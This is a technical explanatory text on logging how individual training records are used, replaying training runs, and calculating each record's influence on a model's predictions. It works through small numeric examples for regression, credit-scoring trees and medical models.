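Cross-validation also complicates the role log. In the brain-scan experiments, the researchers divided each dataset into ten parts and trained ten models, holding out a different part each time, so a person's role depends on the model. Models of this kind also connect similar patients in a graph. In many of them, the held-out people stay in the graph during training and only their diagnoses are hidden. For such a model, the entry "test" would understate how much the developers had used a person's scan.

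FG-Trac did not slow predictions because, according to the paper, it writes no logs at that stage. Yet the paper also lists prediction outcomes among the logs an auditor can retrieve. A deployer who wants to answer questions from decision subjects should check that somebody is recording each prediction and the model version that produced it.

### Storage and time on a larger dataset

For CIFAR-10, 1.2 GB is about 20 kilobytes for each of the 60,000 images. The standard training set contains 50,000 of them, so training for 100 epochs uses images five million times, and 1.2 GB is about 240 bytes per use.

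The brain-scan ledgers are far larger relative to their datasets, at about 1.2 megabytes per person for ABIDE and 0.8 for ADHD-200. ABIDE has 1.50 times as many people as ADHD-200, but its ledger is 2.24 times the size, which is about the square of 1.50. Chen and colleagues write that the ledger grows linearly with the number of subjects and training events, but both ledgers are about 1.4 kilobytes times the square of the number of people. FG-Trac most likely stored something for each pair of people, such as an influence score. The fit to a square is very close, but two datasets can't establish a rule, and training may have run for longer on one than on the other.

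It makes a large difference at scale. The table below assumes ten epochs, 240 bytes per use, and 1.4 kilobytes for each pair of training records.

| Training records | Log of uses | Data for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 MB | 1.4 GB |
| 1 million | 2.4 GB | 1,400 TB |
| 57 million | 137 GB | 4.6 million TB |

A log of every use of 57 million patient histories would fit on a cheap disk. Scoring every pair of record and prediction is not feasible, so developers of large systems would have to calculate scores only for predictions that someone asks about. Even then, the scores for 100 predictions would take up about 8 TB at this rate.

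The running time is harder to extrapolate. FG-Trac added about 0.9 milliseconds per person to each epoch on both brain-scan datasets, but only about 0.003 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10. At those rates, 57 million records would add between three minutes and fourteen hours to each epoch on similar hardware. Much of the higher figure may come from computing the scores rather than from logging, but the paper doesn't report separate times for the two.

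The experiments were all far smaller than Foresight. They ran on one modest GPU in a rented online notebook, and Chen and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. FG-Trac also requires a pipeline that its users can modify, so a hospital that only rents access to a supplier's finished model could not write any of the training logs. The scores require a model with gradients. Many credit-scoring systems use collections of decision trees, which have no gradients of this kind, but the mapping, role and action logs would still work for them.

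### Rebuilding the history from the data order

Database researchers call provenance eager if the system records it as it works, and lazy if someone computes it later on request. Rerunning a preparation script is a lazy method, and training can be rerun in the same way. The seed determines the pseudorandom order in which a program goes through its data, so the original code and data will produce the same batches with the same seed.

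In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Some models read the ordinary version and others read a version without near-duplicates, but all models given the same version read it in the same order. The researchers published 154 checkpoints per model and a script that rebuilds the batch used at each training step, so others can look up which records a model had read by a given checkpoint.

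Each Pythia training batch has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, explains on its code page that item $j$ of step $k$ is at position $1024k + j$ in the shuffled data. Conversely, the sequence at position 5,000,000 was item 832 of step 4,882, so it could have affected the checkpoint saved at step 5,000 but not the one saved at step 4,000.

Storing the shuffled order explicitly takes little space. EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* lists a 649 MB file with the order of 147 million sequences, or between four and five bytes per sequence. On CIFAR-10, FG-Trac's logs took about fifty times as much space for each use of a record, though they also contain times, roles and scores.

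A rebuilt training order can show which texts a model was trained on and how many times, which the dataset's name doesn't. The ordinary Pile has 334 billion tokens, but each model was trained on only 300 billion, so about a tenth of the collection may never have been used. The version without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes and processed some texts twice. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to take their counts from the rebuilt batches.

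These positions, however, refer to sequences, not documents. The training code shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths. *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeats the training of the smaller models with different seeds, therefore uses the term "batch composition" rather than "data order". A document can span two sequences and share both with other documents. If a developer packed patient histories in this way, Ruth's might be split between two batches, and a batch number alone would not identify her. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that, in Pythia, the cuts can also fall in different places on a second pass through the data.

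That paper left out the 2.8-billion-parameter models because their checkpoints seemed not to match the recorded order. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* investigates why. Its author took the model that was supposed to have been trained on the Pile without near-duplicates, restarted its training once on each version of the Pile, and measured how far the results were from the published checkpoints. The run on the ordinary Pile came closer in every setup. For a 70-million-parameter control model, the run on the expected version came closer. The author calls the evidence that the larger model was trained on the ordinary Pile "convincing but not conclusive", since no run reproduced the published parameters exactly.

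If this is right, the official script would give a precise but wrong list of the records used to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model at each step, even though Pythia's developers kept unusually careful records and had no reason to mislead anyone. A seed and a script show only what the program was meant to read. A log that the program writes as it loads each record would have exposed the mix-up on the first day.

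### Replaying a run exactly

Rebuilding the list of records in each batch takes little computing and doesn't depend on how GPUs round numbers. Rebuilding the parameters is much more demanding. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that can do both. For each small group of records, it stores 32 bytes containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and some error checks, and it keeps a separate list of the records in order. Together these took between 48 and 203 bytes per use of a record in three experiments, less than FG-Trac used on CIFAR-10.

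With this log, X reran the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and reproduced every parameter exactly. The rerun took about as long as the original, 53 minutes. It required the same software, deterministic settings and a single GPU, and the developer had to set up the log before training began.

The log also handles deletion better than a seed alone. If Ruth withdraws, X's system replaces her record in the order with a dummy that has no effect on the model, so the other records stay in their original batches. But her identifier remains in the list, and X points out that this may conflict with a deletion policy if the identifier reveals who she is.

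For a high-risk system, a compact list of record identifiers in the order the program actually loaded the records seems the best compromise. It avoids the Pythia problem, stays readable if the original code no longer runs, and would take at most a few gigabytes per epoch even for 57 million patients. The seed and the code are also worth keeping, to check the list.

### Data and models from other organisations

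All these methods start when data enters the developer's system. If a hospital buys X-rays from a data broker, its log can begin with the broker's file but can't show which hospital took each image, who labelled it, or whether the broker had already removed some patients. Ruth's pseudonym might also differ between the broker's log and the hospital's. If both applied plain SHA-256 to her NHS number, the pseudonyms would match and they could trace her record between the logs, but so could anyone else who obtained both. Separate secret keys protect her better, but then the two pseudonyms can be linked only if somebody keeps a table that matches them. A hospital that wants to trace bought records should agree who keeps that table before it signs the contract.

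Components built by others can be easy to overlook. The complications script described by Grafberger and colleagues replaces each patient's surname with a list of numbers from a pretrained word embedding, a table that someone else trained on a large body of text. mlinspect cannot trace those numbers to the training text, though it can trace the surname to a patient's row and check whether the table had an entry for it. Rare non-Western names may not have one.

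Developers commonly take a large general model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, smaller dataset. Their logs can cover every use of every record during fine-tuning but nothing from the earlier training, which may account for nearly everything the system has learned. X's experiments have the same limit because they began with published models. The exact replay of the 2.8-billion-parameter model covers only the additional training, not the 143,000 steps that EleutherAI had already run.

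Upstream developers sometimes don't even name the dataset they used. Biderman and colleagues report that the paper on Jurassic-1, a commercial language model, discussed the Pile at length without stating that the model was trained on it. They got the model to reproduce some of its training data, which revealed that it had been trained on the Pile, and the developers then confirmed this privately.

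A developer who has recorded the order of her training data can use it to test whether someone else's product is a fine-tuned copy of her model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which relies on the tendency of language models to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of her training texts, and tests whether the probabilities rise with the texts' positions in her shuffled order. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the shuffle was random. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million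 or less.

The test connects a model to an earlier training run, not to any particular record. If the original developer kept the order of the training texts, an investigator could then find the batches that contained a given text. But the developer has to cooperate, because the test needs both the texts and their order, and few companies publish either.

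## How is one record's influence on a prediction calculated?

A per-record trace can show that a bank trained its credit model on a false report of a default, but not whether that report cost a later applicant her loan. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining: delete the record, train the model again in the same way, and compare the two models on her case. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, write the result as

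$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z) = \ell(z, \theta_{-i}) - \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is the training record, $z$ is the case in question, $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the original model, and $\theta_{-i}$ denotes those of the model trained without $z_i$. A positive score means that the loss on $z$ would have been higher without the record, so the record helped, while a negative score means that it did harm.

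The loss compares a prediction with the true outcome, but a refused applicant has no outcome because she never had the chance to repay. An investigator can instead use another number computed from the model, such as the estimated probability of default. The score then shows how much the false report raised that probability, whether or not she would have defaulted.

When the investigator already suspects one record and the model trains in minutes, retraining once without it is enough to measure its influence. The investigator needs other methods when training takes a lot of computing power, or when they don't know which record to suspect and want to rank them all. For Foresight, ranking every patient's history by leave-one-out would take 57 million training runs.

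### Three points and a line

Take a model with one parameter, $y = \theta x$, and three training records: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares chooses the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643$$

Without the third record, the slope is (1 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1. The third record raised the slope by 0.643 and the prediction for a new case with $x = 4$ from 4 to about 6.57.

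An influence function estimates this change from the finished model, without retraining. It calculates how fast the slope changes as the record's weight is lowered very slightly, and assumes that this rate stays the same until the weight reaches zero. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, the third record's gradient is 3 × (3 × 1.643 − 6), or −3.214. The curvature, which is how quickly the total gradient changes as $\theta$ changes, is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Dividing −3.214 by 14 gives −0.230, so the estimated slope without the record is 1.413, while the correct value is 1.

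The estimate is off because it divides by 14, the curvature with every record included. The third record supplies 9 of the 14, so removing it leaves 5, and the exact change is −3.214 ÷ 5 = −0.643. Statisticians call the share 9/14 the record's leverage. In a least-squares regression like this one, the exact change in the parameters equals the estimate divided by one minus the leverage, which here is −0.230 ÷ (5/14).

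The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so a credit model with 10 parameters and 100,000 borrowers has an average leverage of 0.0001. This makes the estimate almost exact for a typical borrower. It is less accurate for unusual borrowers, and unusual records are often the ones under investigation. Foresight has more parameters than patients, so the averaging argument does not show that the estimate is accurate for that model.

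### Influence functions and curvature

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. For a model with many parameters, the formula is

$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures the curvature. The formula gives the effect of increasing the record's weight. Multiplying that effect by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training records, estimates the effect of removing the record.

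A record that the model fits badly has a large gradient and so tends to get a large score. The score also depends on the Hessian, which measures how strongly the other records constrain the model. The score is higher when few of them constrain it in the direction in which $z_i$ pushes it. A record's influence can therefore differ from its similarity to the test case. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7. A search for similar images with the same label would have counted that training image as support for the correct prediction.

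The investigator computes the gradient for the case in question, multiplies it by the inverse Hessian, and then takes the product of the result with each training record's gradient. This order saves a great deal of work because the difficult step, multiplying by the inverse Hessian, is done only once. For Foresight's 243 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 59,000 trillion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that never form the whole Hessian, but on large networks these can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

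The formula approximates retraining if the training loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. These conditions roughly hold for a suitably regularised logistic regression, but a large neural network usually has many equally good settings, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is a version of the curvature that can't be negative and $\lambda$ is a damping constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero.

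The score now approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to change its loss on $z_i$, with penalties for altering its predictions on the training data and for moving its parameters. Retraining from scratch could give a quite different result. The estimate also depends on the chosen size of $\lambda$. In the regression above, setting $\lambda$ to the average curvature of 14/3 would halve the estimated change from 0.230 to 0.115.

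Grosse and colleagues made the calculation affordable with an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). It has four steps:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately and ignore curvature between layers.
2. For each layer, estimate two small tables: how its inputs vary together, and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. The two small tables have two million between them.
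3. Use these tables to find a set of independent directions, and measure the curvature along each one.
4. Split the gradient of the case into these directions, divide each part by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and put the parts back together.

The first three steps happen once per model. Each new case then needs only the fourth step and the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. They covered only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores than those they found.

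### Adding up the training steps

TracIn needs no curvature. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the loss on the case during training and credit each change to the record in use at the time. In the idealised version, the program trains on one record at a time. Suppose it starts the three-point regression at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and the case is $x = 4$ with a true value of 4:

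| Record used | Slope after the step | Loss on the case | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 8.00 | |
| (1, 1) | 0.100 | 6.48 | +1.52 |
| (2, 2) | 0.460 | 2.33 | +4.15 |
| (3, 6) | 1.846 | 5.73 | −3.39 |

The credits add up to 2.27, the total fall in the loss, apart from rounding. Leave-one-out lacks this attractive property. But the credits depend on the order of the records and ignore the effects of later steps. The third record would still score −3.39 even if later steps undid its harm.

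Developers train on batches, since one record at a time would be far too slow, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. They also don't usually know during training which cases someone will ask about. The practical version therefore works from saved checkpoints:

$$I_{\text{CP}}(z_i, z) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_c, z_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_c, z)$$

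At each checkpoint $c$, the investigator computes the gradients of the loss on the record and on the case, takes their dot product, and multiplies it by the learning rate $\eta_c$. A positive dot product means that a small training step on the record would also lower the loss on the case. The investigator then adds the results across checkpoints, which assumes that the program used each record once between checkpoints.

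The approximation can get the sign wrong. With the starting point as the only checkpoint, the third record scores 0.1 × (−18) × (−16), or +28.8, although its actual credit was −3.39. The record pushed the slope in the right direction but too far, which cannot be seen from the gradients at the start. Real training takes much smaller steps, but thousands of them may separate one checkpoint from the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies reliance on a few checkpoints as the method's main weakness. Outliers with very large gradients can also get inflated scores, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

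FG-Trac, the logging system from the previous section, uses this formula without the learning rates. If the rate is constant, omitting it rescales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. But developers often lower the rate during training, and the formula then gives late checkpoints too much weight. Suppose a record's gradient product is 2 at an early checkpoint with a rate of 0.1, and −3 at a late one with a rate of 0.01. The weighted score is 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17, which marks the record as helpful, but the unweighted score is 2 − 3 = −1, which marks it as harmful. Logging the learning rate at each checkpoint and including it in the sum would easily correct this.

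### Retraining on subsets of the data

Leave-one-out can miss the influence of a record that has a near-copy. In the hospital example, where a faulty merge put two copies of a mislabelled X-ray in the training set, deleting one copy might change little because the other would remain. Each copy could therefore score near zero, although together they did real damage.

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, deals with this by adding the record to every possible subset of the others and averaging the changes. It borrows the method from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members:

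$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z_i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{z_i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

$D$ is the training set and $v(S)$ is the output of a model trained only on the subset $S$. The division by the number of subsets of the same size gives each size equal weight. For the third point in the regression, with the slope as the output and a slope of 0 when there is no data, the calculation is:

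| Records already present | Slope without the third | Slope with it | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.900 | 0.900 | 1/6 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1.692 | 0.692 | 1/6 |
| both | 1 | 1.643 | 0.643 | 1/3 |

The weighted total is 1.146, compared with a leave-one-out effect of 0.643. The other two records get 0.300 and 0.196. All three values add up to the slope of 1.643, so Data Shapley is suitable for dividing a payment among people who supplied data. An applicant who asks whether she would have got the loan without one false record needs the leave-one-out figure, because the bank had all the other records.

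The number of subsets doubles with every record. For the hospital's 1,000 X-rays it is about 10 to the power of 301, so nobody calculates the value exactly for a real dataset. A simpler method, which Brophy and colleagues call SubSample, uses subsets of one size. It trains a few thousand models on random subsets, then compares the average output of the models trained with the record to the average output of the models trained without it. With subsets of two, the third point's score is 0.796.

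Datamodels turn the same runs into a formula for predicting the output of a model trained on any subset. The investigator trains many models on random subsets, notes each one's output on the case, and fits a linear regression:

$$\hat f(w) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the subset contained record $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the record's influence score. The runs take a lot of computation, but anyone who keeps the trained models can reuse them for every later case.

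TRAK, from 2023, approximates a datamodel with gradients from a few trained models. Storing the full gradients is out of the question for a system of Foresight's size: 57 million histories times 243 million parameters would take up about 55,000 TB for a single checkpoint. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it while roughly preserving the products between gradients. At 4,000 numbers per patient, the store would be about 0.9 TB. For a classifier, the score from one model is

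$$\tau(z_i, z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here, $\phi(z)$ is the shortened gradient of the model's output on the case, $\Phi$ is the table of shortened gradients for all the training records, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to record $i$'s own label. The middle term acts as the curvature, and the last term reduces the score of records the model already fits well. TRAK averages over several models to reduce the effect of chance in training.

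*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) lists TRAK, EK-FAC and LogIX among the dominant tools in practice. LogIX combines shortened gradients with a curvature estimate. These tools normally run after training and make one or two extra passes through the training set.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Since 2025, researchers have been able to calculate a neural network's influence function exactly, without approximating the curvature. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that if the same data can produce different models depending on the random seed, no method can predict the differences between them from the data. Earlier methods therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. MAGIC fixes the seed, the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it can estimate how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. This is more useful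 to an applicant who was refused, because the decision was based on one specific model.

MAGIC gives every record a weight, normally 1, which multiplies its loss in training. The prediction is then a function $f(w)$ of all the weights, and its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is record $i$'s influence. For a set $S$ of removed records, the estimate is

$$f(\text{without } S) \approx f(\text{all}) - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

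An algorithm called REPLAY finds the derivatives by going through the training run backwards:

1. Compute how the prediction depends on the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the step before.
3. Work out how the weight of each record in that batch affected the prediction through that step, and add the result to the record's total.
4. Work out how the prediction depends on the parameters before the step, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

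Unlike TracIn, this method accounts for how all later training steps changed a record's effect. It scores every record's influence on one prediction in a single backward pass. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, the losses the method predicted had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses of models retrained without them.

The derivative is exact, but the estimated effect of removing a record is still a straight-line extrapolation. In the three-point regression, a training run that reached the lowest point would give the same 1.413 as the ordinary influence function, with the same error from leverage. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in a weight doesn't make the derivative jump. Many standard training routines fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the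 scores then omit the records' influence during those steps.

For each prediction, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC's computing time rises in proportion to the number of predictions, however, while theirs hardly rises. MAGIC therefore suits a dispute over one decision better than routine reports to every applicant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by running the backward pass on combinations of predictions and reconstructing the individual scores. With 100 passes for 500 images, the reconstructed scores' correlation with retraining was about half that of the full method.

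Over long training runs, the derivative can grow too large for a computer to store. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to a language model of 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, and the usual 32-bit format can hold numbers only up to about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth made them finite but close to useless for predicting the results of retraining. The method worked over windows of about 100 steps from a saved checkpoint, which is enough for a short fine-tuning run but not for a long training run from scratch.

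### Boosted decision trees

Banks often score applicants with gradient-boosted decision trees, which tend to beat neural networks on tables of data. The model starts from an estimate such as the average default rate, then adds hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Each tree sorts applicants by questions such as "is income above £20,000?" until they reach a leaf, whose value the model adds to the estimate.

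The gradient methods don't apply directly, because removing a borrower can change the questions. An income threshold may jump from £20,000 to £22,000, and a jump has no derivative. Brophy and colleagues therefore tested methods that treat the questions as fixed and estimate only how the record changed the values in the leaves. The value of a leaf, before scaling by the learning rate $\eta$, is

$$v = -\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i + \lambda}$$

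The sums are over the training records in the leaf. Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of record $i$'s loss with respect to its prediction, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the values small.

Suppose a leaf contains four past borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the model currently estimates each one's risk at 20%. With squared error, $g_i$ is the estimate minus the outcome, which is −0.8 for each defaulter and 0.2 for each of the others. Every $h_i$ is 1. If $\lambda$ is zero, $v$ is 1.2/4 = 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the leaf adds 3 percentage points, so a new applicant who lands there has an estimated risk of 23%. If one of the defaults was recorded in error and the bank removes that record, the leaf adds only 1.33 points.

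LeafRefit does this kind of recalculation throughout the model, and LeafInfluence approximates it with derivatives. Both are slow because a change in one leaf alters the errors that every later tree has to correct. In the tests, setting them up took longer than retraining the model without each record in turn.

BoostIn, an adaptation of TracIn by Brophy and colleagues, ignores these knock-on effects. Each tree serves as a checkpoint, and a record gets credit only for trees in which it shares a leaf with the applicant:

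$$I(z_i, z) = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{same leaf}} \frac{\partial \ell(z)}{\partial \hat y_t}\; \eta\, \frac{g_i + h_i v_t}{\sum_j h_j + \lambda}$$

$\hat y_t$ is the applicant's estimate after tree $t$. The part of the formula from $\eta$ onwards approximates the change in her estimate if the record is removed. For the false default, it gives 0.1 × (−0.8 + 0.3)/4, a fall of 1.25 percentage points, but the correct figure is 1.67. The gap has the same cause as in the regression. The record has a leverage of 1/4 in its leaf, and dividing 1.25 by 3/4 gives 1.67.

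Two more methods rely on similarity. TreeSim scores each training record by how often it ends up in the same leaves as the applicant, giving more weight to leaves that hold fewer records. Records with a different outcome get a negative score. TREX uses the same similarity measure to train a simpler model that imitates the trees. Its scores describe this simpler model, whose predictions can be split into contributions from the training records.

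Brophy and colleagues compared these methods on 22 datasets with four popular software packages, using 13 of the smaller datasets for the slow methods. They removed or relabelled the records with the highest scores, retrained, and measured how much worse the predictions became. BoostIn did as well as or better than the others in most tests and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as LeafInfluence. LeafRefit, TREX and TreeSim were more effective than BoostIn for changing a prediction by editing labels. For finding wrong labels, BoostIn was only slightly better than checking the records with the highest loss.

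Leave-one-out did surprisingly badly at choosing groups of records. It always found the single record whose removal mattered most, but removing its two top-ranked records had less effect on average than removing only the first. Deleting one record often rearranged the trees, and deleting the next could undo the change. Brophy and colleagues conclude that keeping the trees' questions fixed works better for groups because it filters out this noise.

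When someone complains about one record, however, any change it made to the trees' structure matters. If a falsely recorded default moved a threshold and put an applicant in a worse leaf, the record harmed her, and BoostIn would miss that harm. Boosted trees are usually quick to train, so a bank can use BoostIn to pick out a few suspect records and then retrain without each one in turn.

### What an auditor can calculate with less access

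All these methods start from the training records. A developer can use any of them, but an outside auditor is limited by what the developer hands over.

| Method | Also needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | training code | one retraining per record |
| Datamodels | training code | many retrainings, reusable for other predictions |
| EK-FAC | final parameters | one curvature estimate, then a gradient per record |
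| TracIn | checkpoints and learning rates | a gradient per record at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | one or more trained models | a gradient per record for each model, reusable |
| MAGIC | code, seeds and data order | three to five trainings per prediction |
| BoostIn | the trees and training settings | one pass through the trees per record |

An auditor who has the training data and the final parameters, but no checkpoints from earlier in training, can still use EK-FAC, or TRAK with a single model. TracIn reduces to one gradient product, which Lee and colleagues found had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. An auditor who has the parameters and one patient's record, and no other training data, can also calculate that product, but can't estimate the curvature that EK-FAC needs or tell whether the score is large compared with other patients' scores.

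Sometimes the auditor can see only the last layer, for example when a hospital has added its own final layer to a supplier's network. If the supplier provides the numbers that the network passes to that layer for each record, the auditor can use the representer method, on which TREX is based. She fits a new last layer with a penalty on large weights, whose output is then exactly a sum over the training records:

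$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{f}_z \rangle, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, \frac{\partial \ell(z_i)}{\partial \hat y_i}$$

Here, $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_z$ are the last layer's inputs for the record and the case, $\hat y_i$ is the new layer's output on the record, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A record scores highly if its last-layer inputs resemble the case's and the model fits it badly. The scores can't measure how any record affected the earlier layers.

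Without access to the model's parameters, an auditor can train a substitute on the same data and calculate scores on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tried this with TRAK. One target was an image classifier called ResNet-9, trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They measured how well the scores ranked the outputs of versions of the target retrained on random subsets, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance:

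| Substitute | Size relative to the target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Tiny version | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

A substitute model's similarity in design to the target mattered more than its size. A substitute with a sixty-sixth of the parameters did twice as well as a larger network with a less similar structure. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitutes to imitate the target's answers, which an auditor allowed to query the model could do, but this hardly improved the scores. Two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. A regulator who wants to use a substitute should therefore ask what kind of model the company uses before asking for access to its predictions.

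Even the substitute with the right design reached only 0.32, and that figure reflects how models of this type respond to the data on average. The scores can suggest which records a lender should check, but they can't establish why the lender's own model refused a particular applicant. Zhang and colleagues also gave their auditor the full training set, which a bank or hospital will rarely give to an outsider.

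## How far can an influence score be trusted as evidence?

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without a certain record. Anyone with the data, the code and enough computing power can retrain the model and check, so researchers judge a scoring method by how well its predictions match the results.

### Testing scores by retraining

The simplest test compares each record's score with the result of leave-one-out retraining. It takes a training run for every record, and most of the changes are tiny. The more common test retrains on random subsets of the data and calculates the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

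$$\text{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\{f_{S_j}(z)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} I(z_i, z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

$S_1$ to $S_m$ are subsets of equal size, often half the training set, and $f_{S_j}(z)$ is the output on case $z$ of a model trained on $S_j$. The second part adds up the influence scores of the records in each subset, where a positive score means the record should raise the output. $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers then average the result over many cases.

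The three-point regression from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. Its records are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the output is the slope. The influence function gives them scores of −0.046, −0.184 and 0.230. For comparison, a naive method scores each record by the square of its $x$. Ranks are in brackets:

| Records kept | Slope after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of naive scores |
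|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.000 (1) | −0.230 (1) | 5 (1) |
| First and third | 1.900 (3) | 0.184 (3) | 10 (2) |
| Second and third | 1.692 (2) | 0.046 (2) | 13 (3) |

If $d_j$ is the difference between subset $j$'s two ranks, then $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_j^2 / (m(m^2-1))$. For the influence function, every difference is zero, so $\rho = 1$. For the naive method, two subsets each differ by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

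The influence function estimated the third record's effect on the slope at 0.230, when the true effect was 0.643. Its LDS was still perfect, because the LDS measures only whether the subsets are ranked in the right order. But an applicant who missed a loan by two percentage points of estimated risk needs to know the size of the effect.

Real tests take far more computing. *Integrated Influence* (2025) trained 5,000 models for a single test. Such tests also assume that the effects of individual records add up. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, states this assumption explicitly.

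A good LDS is also evidence about a type of model, not about the particular model that made a decision, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In one experiment, they calculated TRAK scores for a dataset with the language model GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning it on that dataset. The scores had an LDS of 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.16 after. The earlier model had never been trained on the records, so its scores can't measure their effect on it. The scores probably reflect which records resemble each other in ways relevant to GPT-2.

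### Random seeds

Changing the random seed can alter a prediction more than removing a record does, which makes the effect of a single record hard to measure.

Suppose a false report of a default raises an applicant's estimated risk by 0.1 percentage points on average, while changing the random seed typically moves it by 1 point. The difference in estimated risk between a model trained with the report and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, fourteen times the effect. The bank would need about 800 pairs of models to reduce the uncertainty to half the size of the effect. If it removed 100 reports that all pushed in the same direction, the estimated risk would change by about 10 points, and a single pair of models would show it. The effect of a group is therefore much easier to measure, but the bank can't tell from it how much any one report contributed.

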